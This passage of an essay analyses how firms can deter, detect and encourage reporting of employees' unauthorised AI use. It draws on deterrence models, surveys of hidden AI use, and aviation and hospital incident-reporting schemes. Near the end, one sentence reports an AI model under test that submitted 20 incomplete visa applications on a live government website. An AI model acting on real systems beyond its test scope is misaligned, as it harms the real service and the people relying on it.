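| First slip, such as misreading the list of approved tools | A message naming the file and the rule, and a short talk with the compliance officer | Message the same day, talk within a week | 6 months |
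| Second slip in that time, or a first deliberate upload | Written warning, and three months in which the compliance officer reviews all of the employee's AI use | Decision within 15 working days | 12 months |
| Deliberate upload while a warning stands | Final warning and loss of part of the year's bonus | Decision within 15 working days | 24 months |
| Deliberate, repeated exposure of protected data | Dismissal | Access to client files ends the same day, decision within 20 working days | Permanent |

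The deadlines are there for practical reasons, since the evidence that speed itself deters is thin. An employee who hears nothing for a month will go on uploading files and won't remember why she sent the first. The 15 days include the ten working days that the firm's rule gives her to reply. (Someone who reports her own breach should fare better than the table provides.)

Penalties do little to prevent slips, so the first response mostly informs the employee that the firm sees uploads, and she can no longer say she didn't know the rule. Software can send the message, so the firm can respond to nearly every upload it logs without asking a manager to punish anyone. Some staff may assume they can make one upload without being punished. The firm can limit this by going straight to a written warning when the evidence shows the upload was deliberate, for example if someone used a personal account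 to get around a block.

Economic theory alone doesn't justify treating a second breach more harshly. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, found that the best penalty for a repeat offense may be higher, lower or the same, depending on what people gain from the offense. The better argument is that a second breach is stronger evidence of fault. An employee who uploads a file a month after getting a message about the last one probably isn't making the same innocent mistake, so a manager can be more confident that a warning is fair.

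The written warning deters the adviser only when the chance of a penalty is above her 2% threshold. The three months of review raise that chance for people who have already broken the rule. At a 20% chance, a second penalty worth $3,000 has an expected cost of $600, ten times what the shortcut is worth to her. The firm should not take away her approved AI tool as a punishment, because that would make the public chatbot more useful to her.

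Each entry expires so that the penalties stay proportionate. Otherwise, an employee with a five-year-old warning could lose part of her bonus for uploading a single file, and managers would start ignoring violations. The final warning lasts longest because it follows a knowing violation, and it leaves her with a job to lose. Lying when the firm asks about an upload should move the case down one row of the table. In *Couvrette*, the judge punished what he called an attempted cover-up as well as the fake cases, while another Oregon firm that promptly admitted to two fake citations satisfied its court by remedying the mistake (NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026)).

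Dismissal needs the strongest evidence, so the firm should use it only where a log or similar record shows what the employee uploaded. This sudden jump in both the penalty and the care taken over it is defensible. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) showed that when mistakes have serious consequences, the best penalty and the best level of care sometimes jump as harm increases instead of rising smoothly. A single deliberate upload of the whole client database also belongs in the last row, since it exposes hundreds of people at once. Cutting off access on the first day protects those clients while the firm is still deciding what the employee did.

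## Foreseeing when penalties lead people to hide their AI use

An employee who fears a penalty can stop breaking the rule, or she can keep breaking it and make the breach harder to find. For example, a financial adviser might photograph a client's file and use a chatbot on her own phone instead of pasting the file into the chatbot on her work laptop. Concealment is any effort that lowers the chance of detection while the breach continues. The condition b > p × s leaves out concealment because it allows only the firm to change the probability of a penalty.

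In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) modeled law enforcement when offenders can spend resources to reduce their chance of being fined. Malik found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because this spending is a cost. The hours that staff spend hiding their AI use likewise benefit nobody, and a harsher penalty gives them reason to spend more time on it. This is another reason to doubt Becker's strategy of catching few people and punishing them severely.

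### When hiding pays

Suppose again that using the unapproved chatbot is worth $60 to the adviser. If she uses it openly on her work laptop, the firm catches and penalizes her 20% of the time. If she spends $10 worth of effort on using her phone instead, that falls to 2%. For a penalty that costs her s, her choices are worth

open breach = 60 − 0.20 × s

hidden breach = 60 − 10 − 0.02 × s

following the rule = 0

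Hiding costs her $10 and lowers the chance of a penalty by 18 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if 18% of the penalty is more than $10, which means a penalty above about $56 (10 / 0.18). Below that, she breaks the rule openly. Above it, she hides, and her expected gain is $50 minus 2% of the penalty, so she complies only once the penalty reaches $2,500 (50 / 0.02). If she had no way to hide, a penalty of $300 would be enough to make her comply (60 / 0.20).

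A firm that counts only the breaches it catches would mistake hidden use for compliance. Suppose 100 advisers like her each paste one file into the chatbot. With a $50 penalty, the firm catches about 20 of them. When it raises the penalty to $300, it catches two. That looks like a 90% improvement, but all 100 are still using the chatbot, now on phones the firm can't inspect.

Write c for the cost of hiding. The two turning points are then

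hiding starts at s = c / (p open − p hidden)

compliance starts at s = (b − c) / p hidden

The chance of catching open use appears only in the first line. If the firm doubles its monitoring of laptops, so that it catches 40% of open use, the adviser starts hiding at a penalty of $26 instead of $56, but still doesn't comply until it reaches $2,500. Catching more hidden use works much better. If the firm instead caught 10% of it, she would start hiding at $100 (10 / 0.10) and comply at $500 (50 / 0.10).

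The firm can also reduce her gain from the forbidden tool by approving one that is nearly as good. If that cut her gain to $10, hiding would cost as much as she stood to gain, so she would never hide, and a $50 penalty would deter open use (10 / 0.20). A mediocre approved tool that left her a gain of $30 would help less, because she would hide her use at any penalty between $56 and $1,000. Alternatively, the firm can make hiding more laborious, for instance by keeping client files in a system that shows one page at a time. If hiding cost her $55, it would never be her best choice, and a penalty above $300 would deter her from using the forbidden tool.

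| Situation | Breaks the rule openly | Hides | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm catches 2% of hidden use | Below $56 | $56 to $2,500 | Above $2,500 |
| Firm catches 10% of hidden use | Below $100 | $100 to $500 | Above $500 |
| Mediocre approved tool, leaving a gain of $30 | Below $56 | $56 to $1,000 | Above $1,000 |
| Good approved tool, leaving a gain of $10 | Below $50 | Never | Above $50 |
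| Hiding costs $55 | Below $300 | Never | Above $300 |

The firm could also add a surcharge for breaches that someone tried to hide. On top of a $300 penalty, the surcharge would have to exceed $2,200 to deter the adviser, because she has only a 2% chance of paying it. If the firm caught 10% of hidden use, a surcharge of just over $200 would be enough. Punishing concealment is therefore a reasonable addition if the firm has some way to discover it, such as planted markers or random audits, but is otherwise close to useless.

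Penalties still deter some staff in this model. With a $300 penalty, a hidden breach has an expected cost of $16 ($10 of effort plus 2% of $300), so staff who would gain less than that from the chatbot comply. If staff couldn't hide their use, the same penalty would deter everyone who stood to gain less than $60. Concealment therefore shrinks the deterred group to the people who want the tool least. Malik noted that avoidance costs also give an authority a reason to screen people when it doesn't want to deter every offense. A firm can screen staff in a similar way with an exception process, which lets those with a strong need for a forbidden tool ask for permission instead of hiding their use.

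### What approved tools displaced

In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people, mostly senior, at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one operator reported no shadow AI, and its representative credited this to early and thorough blocking of unapproved tools. People at the other 26 called shadow AI common, and one interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it.

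The operator that blocked AI early may have prevented the habit from forming. But its managers would have reported the same thing if staff had moved their AI use to their own phones, and one operator's case isn't enough to tell which happened.

Most of the other operators used monitoring, training and conversation more than punishment, and several treated incidents as a chance to teach. The model predicts that people with little to fear won't hide their AI use, and these operators did see a lot of it. One recorded more than 1,300 alerts from its data-loss controls in a month, and another found in its logs that a huge volume of documents was going to ChatGPT. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts for regulators. The people interviewed attributed this to ignorance and good intentions, and most thought the harm was minor.

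Many operators had introduced approved tools, usually Microsoft's Copilot, and thought they reduced the risk, but shadow AI persisted. Some staff had started with ChatGPT before any policy existed and kept using it out of habit. Others wanted a feature the approved tool lacked, or couldn't get access to the tool. This resembles the mediocre tool in the table, which still leaves people enough to gain from using an unapproved one. One operator narrowed the gap between the tools by telling staff who preferred ChatGPT or Claude that they could switch on some of the same models inside Copilot.

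Approved tools also brought a new kind of unapproved use. Staff used them on data they were allowed to open, but for purposes nobody had assessed. At one operator, AI analysis could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access control. Suppliers also sometimes switched on AI features in existing software without warning. Blocking outside chatbots doesn't prevent either problem.

Several managers feared that a strict ban would push AI use onto personal devices, where, as one said, "we can't see it at all". Another pointed out that staff can photograph a screen. These are predictions, and most of the managers preferred monitoring anyway. An operator that can't see personal devices also can't measure how much AI use moves to them. The predictions do fit the deterrence calculation, though, because a ban that can't be enforced on personal phones doesn't change the chance of catching hidden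 use.

### How many people hide their AI use

Survey estimates of hidden AI use vary widely depending on the question. The most quoted figure comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), in which 57% of employees reported using AI in non-transparent ways. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents reported how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own and how often they had avoided revealing that they had used AI. The 57% includes everyone who answered "rarely", while about four in ten answered "sometimes" or more often to each question. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, has an interest in companies worrying about AI governance, but the university's researchers led the design, data collection and analysis, according to *Trust, Use and Attitudes towards Artificial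 Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025).

Neither question mentions a rule. Someone who lets a chatbot tidy an email and doesn't mention it has in a sense avoided revealing AI use, but hasn't broken any policy. The figure therefore includes much behavior that no employer would penalize.

PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) addresses forbidden use more directly. The market research firm Wakefield Research ran the survey in April 2026 for PagerDuty, which sells software to IT departments. The survey covered 1,250 office workers outside IT, at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, in the US, Britain, Australia and Japan. Of those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used tools that they believed company policy did not allow. The headline suggests that the figure applies to all office professionals, and TechRadar's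 *'Intentionally hide using AI'* repeated the mistake. Some of the tools may have been allowed, since the question was about what people believed.

Hiding AI use is separate from using a forbidden tool, and 38% had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing the AI's part. PagerDuty also asked those who used AI at work why they would hide it. The top reasons included avoiding scrutiny from managers (33%), restrictive company policies (30%) and judgment from coworkers (30%), while 29% said they wouldn't hide it. Because the question was hypothetical, the answers are better evidence of people's motives than of how many hide their AI use.

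PagerDuty also found that 48% of the people who had used forbidden tools had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. That figure counts people, not breaches, so the chance of a penalty for each breach could be much lower. If each person had broken the rule 50 times, a 1.3% chance of a penalty each time would be enough to produce the 48%. An adviser deciding whether to paste one more file will care about the chance of a penalty for that breach.

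In a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models, 46% said they would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name, while 54% thought other people should. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* notes that the company did not disclose how it chose its sample. The poll is weak evidence of how common hiding is, though the gap between the two answers is believable.

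Severe penalties don't eliminate hidden AI use. According to Quartz, KPMG Australia caught 28 employees using AI to cheat on internal exams. One, a partner, was fined $10,000 for cheating on a test about AI ethics.

### Hiding from judgment instead of penalties

Some people hide AI use that breaks no rule. A formal penalty applies only if the firm finds a breach, but colleagues may think less of someone whenever they see her use AI, even if the firm allows it. If the adviser expects this judgment to cost her $15 and hiding costs her $10, she hides her use of the approved tool even if the firm has abolished every penalty.

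Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested whether people expect to be judged negatively for using AI, and whether they are right. The details of their four experiments come from Dolan (2025), *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to disclose the tool. This experiment matters most for concealment because the tools differed in whether they used AI, not in whether they were allowed, so fear of discipline can't easily explain the result.

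The second experiment showed that the fear was justified. Another 1,215 people rated employees who were described as having received help from AI, a colleague or nobody. They saw the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

In the third, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't, while managers who were frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily.

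In the last experiment, 1,006 people rated candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalized emails. For digital tasks that suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and raters thought AI users were slightly better suited to the work. An adviser whose manager uses the same tool has less to fear than one whose manager distrusts it. In all four experiments, online participants formed first impressions of strangers. Reif thought the penalty might be weaker among people who already know each other.

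Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found a similar fear among people doing paid work. He hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that an HR specialist's assessment would decide who got a better-paid second job. The specialist saw only the accuracy of some freelancers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

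Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Making these switches visible cut the figure to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. No rule prohibited using the AI, and the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be next time. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their strong track records didn't help. When Almog rehired some of them to assess one another, they marked people down for relying on AI, even though their own pay depended on picking the most accurate partner.

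These workers used a helpful tool less because they couldn't hide their use, but people who can hide it often do. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* reports three studies in which 1,678 people completed a small job application for real rewards and 477 evaluators judged the results. Requiring applicants to disclose AI use greatly reduced the use that evaluators could see, but some applicants used AI in ways that avoided both detection and disclosure. HR professionals who didn't know about the AI rated these applications the highest. As applicants learned more about the tradeoff, nearly twice as many chose to hide their AI use.

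Hiding AI use therefore has a benefit the basic model leaves out, because a user who discloses it may get less credit for the same work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025, *Research*) showed reviewers the same code with different accounts of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average.

Admitting AI use lowers trust, but being found out later lowers it more, according to research described by the University of Arizona. Suppose the adviser would lose $30 worth of reputation by admitting it and $100 worth if exposed, and that hiding it takes $10 worth of effort. Hiding saves her $20 but risks $100, so it is better for her if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Managers are not good at spotting AI use, according to Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI*, so many people will think the chance is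 lower than that.

A firm can easily mistake fear of colleagues' judgment for fear of penalties. The rewritten rule for the adviser's firm requires her to name the AI tool in the client's file whenever it drafted a text for the client, and her colleagues will see that note. If she minds what they think, she could leave the note out, but the approved tool's log would show that she had used it. She may decide that a chatbot on her phone is safer, and so break the rules out of fear of judgment when she could have used AI within them. Abolishing penalties or promising leniency would not remove this reason to hide. Sending the note only to the compliance officer would, but then the client would not see it either.

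An anonymous survey asking staff whether they hide their use of *approved* tools can help show whether they fear judgment or penalties. Those who hide approved tools are probably avoiding judgment, and the most useful response may be for managers to talk openly about their own AI use. Those who hide only forbidden tools are more likely to be avoiding penalties.

Mistaken penalties can make honest people hide too. If a detector gives the adviser a 5% chance of a wrongful $300 penalty for permitted use, her expected cost is $15. Hiding might cost her $10 and cut the chance to 0.5%, which lowers her total expected cost to $11.50, so she hides. *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof* argues that when offenders can hide, the best standard of proof is weaker than "more likely than not". That argument is about criminals, and an employer should hesitate to apply it to staff, because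 a weaker standard also frightens the people whose AI use the employer wants to see.

### Monitoring that makes rule-breaking more likely

Monitoring may also weaken people's own reluctance to break a rule. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could be because employers monitor people who misbehave, so Thiel and colleagues then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the rest.

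The researchers' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for what they do. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. When the researchers treated participants respectfully and paid the reward they had promised, monitored people cheated less.

The idea fits into the condition for a breach if people also feel a cost of their own, m, when they break a rule they accept. They then break it when

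b > p × s + m

Suppose pasting the file would make the adviser feel as bad as losing $45 (m = $45), and there is a 1% chance of a $2,000 penalty, an expected loss of $20. The total is $65, more than the $60 she would gain, so she keeps the rule. The firm then installs software that doubles the chance of a penalty to 2%, but she resents it and m falls to $15. The total is now $55, so she pastes the file. If the software had raised the chance to 20%, the expected penalty alone would have been $400, and her feelings would hardly have mattered. The worst results therefore come from monitoring that everyone resents and that catches almost nobody.

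The evidence for the effect is limited because the experiment was small and the participants had no job to lose by cheating. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific act when a response follows at once. *Cleaning House* supports this with far more data, from 392 restaurants whose owners introduced software to detect theft by staff. It compared restaurants that had the software with those that had not yet adopted it, and found less theft and higher productivity in those that had it. Theft has a clear definition and nobody thinks it helps the restaurant, whereas staff who use a chatbot often believe they are helping their employer. The adviser's firm can still use this method by monitoring uploads of client files and not the rest of her screen.

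The fairness of the rule itself also matters. *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations* (Ertan, Crossland et al., 2018), a review for the British government, concluded that people who find security policies unfair or too time-consuming are likely to find more convenient ways of using technology. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% thought their company had different AI rules for its leaders or applied the rules to them differently, and people who believe this can use it to excuse breaking the rules.

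### The case for and against strict bans

In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 67% of employees who said their organization had banned generative AI had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools. The share was 56% where a policy guided AI use, 33% where there was no policy and 38% among employees who didn't know whether there was one. The report concluded that outright bans may be ineffective.

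The figures can't establish that bans cause uploads. Organizations that hold sensitive data or have had a leak are more likely to ban AI. Employees without a policy may also be less aware that a file counts as sensitive. And the comparison seems to cover only people who use AI at work, and a ban should reduce their number. Suppose that without a policy, 70 of 100 staff use AI and 33% of them upload company data, which makes 23 people. If a ban leaves only the 30 boldest users and 67% of them upload data, that makes 20 people. The ban has reduced the number of uploaders even though the percentage of users who upload has doubled.

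A comparison of the same group before and after a ban is more informative, and one exists for reviewers of scientific papers. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale screened papers and reviews submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research from 2021 to 2024. The association banned reviewers from using language models in late 2023. Detections of AI text in reviews fell by 50%, then more than doubled by early 2024, according to Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*. Detected AI use in reviews was therefore at least back to its old level within months.

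This rebound looks like the pop-up warnings that office workers soon forgot, but there are other explanations. AI use was rising everywhere, so detections might have risen further without the ban. Some reviewers may also have learned to rewrite AI text so that the detector missed it, which would make the true rebound larger. The journals' disclosure rule for authors was no more effective. In 2024 the detector found probable AI text in 23% of abstracts, and *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI.

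The best evidence that a ban can work is still ICML's randomized comparison. Reviewers under the ban used AI less than those under the permissive rule, although many still broke the ban.

A strict ban can be the right choice where a single upload would do serious harm, because minimizing uploads may then matter more than detecting all of those that remain. All 27 Australian operators, including those that disliked bans, had blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after government advice. Staff can accept a ban on one tool more easily than a ban on all of them, since they can use another chatbot.

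The timing of a ban also matters. The operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked the tools before its staff came to depend on them. A firm that bans ChatGPT after its advisers have used it every day for two years takes away something they value.

A ban also works better with a barrier. If the firm's systems stop the adviser from uploading or copying a client's file, she can break the rule only by photographing the pages, and she may not think a summary is worth that. If she can't use AI openly and hiding her use costs $55, a penalty of just over $250 would stop her (5 / 0.02), a tenth of what it takes when hiding costs $10. The barrier provides most of the deterrence here, and the penalty deters those who are still tempted.

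Several of the Australian operators restricted public AI tools only once an approved one was available. This order is better for most firms because a ban without a substitute leads staff to use AI on their phones, and they may keep doing so after the substitute arrives. If some data is too sensitive to wait, the firm can ban uploads of that data at once and allow other uses until it has an approved tool.

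## Getting people to report breaches

When the financial adviser gives a client's file to a chatbot on her own phone, the firm's logs don't record it, but she knows what she sent. A firm can encourage her to disclose it by offering self-report leniency, which means a reduced penalty, or none, for people who report their own breach. However, leniency could weaken the rule.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a firm can get people to report their own breaches with little loss of deterrence. Suppose the firm catches and penalizes 10% of breaches, and the penalty costs the employee $1,000. Someone who breaks the rule and stays silent can expect to lose $100. If the penalty for a self-reported breach is $99, reporting is a dollar cheaper, so everyone who breaks the rule reports it. Deterrence hardly changes, because a person tempted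 to break the rule now weighs the benefit against $99 instead of $100. The firm learns of every breach instead of one in ten, without investigating anyone who came forward. People who dislike risk also gain, since they swap a small chance of a large loss for a certain small one.

The penalty for a self-reported breach can't fall far below $100 without encouraging some breaches. Pasting the file is worth $60 to the adviser, so a $99 penalty deters her. If the penalty is $40, she pastes the file, reports herself and comes out $20 ahead.

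The chance of a penalty also has to stay at 10%. If many people report and the compliance officer cuts his audits as a result, that chance might fall to 2%. The expected penalty for silence is then $20, and nobody will pay $99 to report. The bargain works worst for the breaches the firm is least able to detect, because the chance of a penalty is low from the start. The adviser with her phone already faces only a 2% chance, so she wouldn't report if the penalty for doing so were above $20. But a penalty that low would let her colleagues paste files openly and confess afterward.

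### Why people stay silent when reporting looks cheaper

The calculation leaves out informal sanctions. Suppose the adviser would lose some of her colleagues' respect if they found out, and that this would be as bad for her as losing $250. Staying silent now has an expected cost of 10% of $1,250, or $125, while confessing openly costs her $250 for certain, so she stays silent even if the firm imposes no penalty. If only an outsider hears the confession, the $250 loss might shrink to $20, and she would report the breach as long as the penalty for doing so was below $105.

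She may also doubt that the firm will keep its word. If she expects the full $1,000 penalty when the firm breaks its promise, reporting is worthwhile only if she is more than 90% sure that the firm will keep it, even if it promises complete forgiveness. If the promised penalty for reporting is $50, she has to be about 95% sure. Hearing that one colleague confessed and then lost his job could easily make her less sure than that.

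People who break the rule regularly have another reason not to report a breach, because a report draws attention to them. If an analyst's weekly uploads are worth $150 each and carry a 10% chance of a $1,000 penalty, he expects to gain $50 from each one. Reporting an upload saves him at most the $100 expected penalty for it. But if the report led the firm to watch him and the chance of a penalty rose to 20%, further uploads would no longer be worthwhile, and he would lose the $500 he expected to gain from the next ten.

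### The aviation system

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System avoids most of these problems by having one agency receive reports of violations and another punish violators. According to the pilots' association AOPA, it was created after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed how little the parties in aviation told one another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and penalizes pilots, started the program in April 1975. It soon had NASA, which has no power over a pilot's license, receive and analyze the reports instead.

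The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a safety problem to NASA, whether or not it caused harm. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy, then deletes anything else in the report that could identify someone. The FAA promises not to seek these reports and, with narrow exceptions, not to use them in enforcement. It says NASA has never breached confidentiality. NASA also bars its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

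Consider a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude and reports it. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still rule that she broke the rules. But she can produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will then neither fine her nor suspend her license, provided that

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified,
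- the FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

This bargain differs from Kaplow and Shavell's, in which the authority accepts a lower penalty in exchange for knowing who broke the rule. NASA tells the FAA about the hazard, for instance that crews keep misreading the same chart, but never who the pilot was. The waiver gives the pilot a reason to report, and she has little need to trust anyone's promise because NASA has no names to hand over. The five-year bar counts earlier violations that the FAA proved, not earlier reports, so frequent reporting never counts against her. Deliberate violators get no waiver, so the deterrent against them is unchanged.

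NASA asks people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, and it forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names attached. An accident needs a full investigation, and investigators have to know who was flying.

### Just culture in hospitals

Hospitals can't easily copy this arrangement, because the employer that collects the reports also disciplines staff. Many have tried to reassure staff with a principle called just culture, under which the response to an incident depends on the kind of behavior behind it. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* distinguishes human error, at-risk behavior (a risky habit) and recklessness (conscious disregard of a substantial risk). The examples below are hypothetical.

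| Behavior | In a hospital | Under an AI use policy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials | An adviser pastes an email thread without noticing the account numbers at the bottom | Redesign the work, for instance by storing the vials apart or adding a warning to the software |
| Risky habit | A nurse skips the barcode scan because the scanner is slow and nothing has ever gone wrong | An adviser no longer checks whether a tool is on the approved list | Coaching |
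| Recklessness | A nurse gives a drug after a colleague warns that the patient is allergic to it | An analyst gets around a block to upload the client database | Possible discipline |

Two advisers who make the same mistake get the same treatment, even if a fraudster obtains one client's data and nobody ever sees the other's. This is fairer than judging them by the outcome alone, and it encourages reporting, because people who have just made a mistake often don't know yet how it will turn out.

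A risky habit is hard to tell from recklessness because the difference depends on what the person was thinking. A nurse who has skipped 500 scans may have stopped noticing the risk or may have decided to accept it. A manager who can choose either label keeps the power to punish, and staff know this. Some supporters of just culture would avoid this problem by dropping punishment altogether. *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* describes their argument that retribution stops organizations from learning, and that they should try to repair the harm instead.

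### Whether more reports made hospitals safer

A rise in reports can mean that staff are making more mistakes or that they are hiding fewer. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had more detected errors. Her explanation was that nurses in those units felt able to talk about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them for fear of blame. Another researcher, who visited the units without knowing the error figures, also found that they differed in how openly people discussed errors. Eight units is a small sample, but the result suggests that firms can be misled if they judge departments by how few breaches they report.

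England has far more data. Its national system for reporting patient safety incidents opened in 2003 and received 66,931 reports from acute hospitals by 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) credit the growth to government pressure and the willingness of staff, so it can't be attributed to leniency. But when they compared hospital trusts using 2011 data, trusts where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents received fewer reports. Trusts that encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told staff what had changed as a result received more. These links are weak. The strongest, between encouragement and reporting, accounts for about 7% of the variation in how trusts ranked.

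Hospital trusts that reported more incidents had neither higher nor lower death rates, and Howell and colleagues advise against using report counts to judge safety. Their comparison covers a single year, so it can't show whether a hospital becomes safer after its staff start reporting more. Death rates would also be slow to show an improvement, because about 70% of the reported incidents harmed nobody.

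A simpler reason to doubt that reporting did much for safety is that hospitals rarely act on the reports they receive. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports led to a written recommendation on how to prevent a repeat. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* argues that hospitals collect too much data and do too little with it, which frustrates the people who report.

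Most incidents go unreported. *Incident reporting systems* cites a comparison with patients' charts in which the reporting system contained only 15% of the incidents found in the charts. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* attributes underreporting to fear of punishment and doubt that reporting improves anything.

Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, contrast hospitals with aviation, shipping and nuclear power, where organizations investigate reports, act on them and tell the people who made them what happened. In their scheme, the nurses on a ward choose one problem, learn to describe its causes, report every instance for about three months and then hear what will change. A pilot showed that the scheme was practical, and a randomized trial on 20 wards was to test whether it works. A firm could copy this cheaply by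 asking for reports on a single question, such as why people still use ChatGPT when they have an approved tool.

### Whether leniency invites carelessness

People choose how careful to be, even though they don't choose to make slips. Suppose the adviser can check an email thread for account numbers before pasting it into an approved tool. The check takes $2 worth of her time and cuts the chance of a slip from 5% to 1%. If a slip has an expected cost to her of $100, checking saves her $4 on average, so she checks. If the firm forgives every reported slip and reporting costs her nothing, checking saves her nothing and she stops.

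This objection applies less to the pilots' scheme, because a careless pilot may die in a crash, whereas the client bears most of the harm when an adviser is careless.

Part of the reply is that reporting always takes some trouble. If she has to fill in a form and talk with someone about what went wrong, and she would pay $60 to avoid this, checking saves her 4% of $60, or $2.40, so she still checks. In this example, she will stay careful and keep reporting if avoiding that trouble is worth between $50 and $100 to her. Below that range she stops being careful, and above it she stops reporting. The other part is that the firm can use what it learns. If ten advisers report the same slip, software that removes account numbers automatically will prevent more leaks than extra care from all ten.

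### AI incident schemes so far

No AI reporting scheme of 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a neutral recipient, conditional forgiveness and feedback to the reporter, though several people have proposed parts of such a scheme. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the aviation system as a model of confidential reporting. On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also cited aviation when he proposed that interested countries try out voluntary reporting of AI failures and near misses by governments, businesses and other users. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), the hosts of the meeting promised expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say they had accepted the idea.

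Existing reporting arrangements cover companies. In 2025, AI firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. In October 2026, Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after failing to load the practice form. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). A duty to disclose gives a company little reason to report an incident that nobody else could discover. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to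 report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

Experts disagree about whether companies should have to report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes making these reports compulsory and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, prefers voluntary channels, arguing that a broad duty could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members have an interest in this argument because they would bear the duty, but the history of aviation supports it, since pilots' reports to NASA are voluntary.

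The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* urges ordinary employers to assure staff that disclosing AI use will have no negative consequences. Such a broad promise is hard to believe from a firm that also dismisses people for uploading material to AI tools, so it is better to state exactly what staff can disclose without being punished.

### A reporting scheme for AI breaches

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven choices that the designers of any scheme must make, including who receives reports, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens afterward. The adviser's firm could settle them like this:

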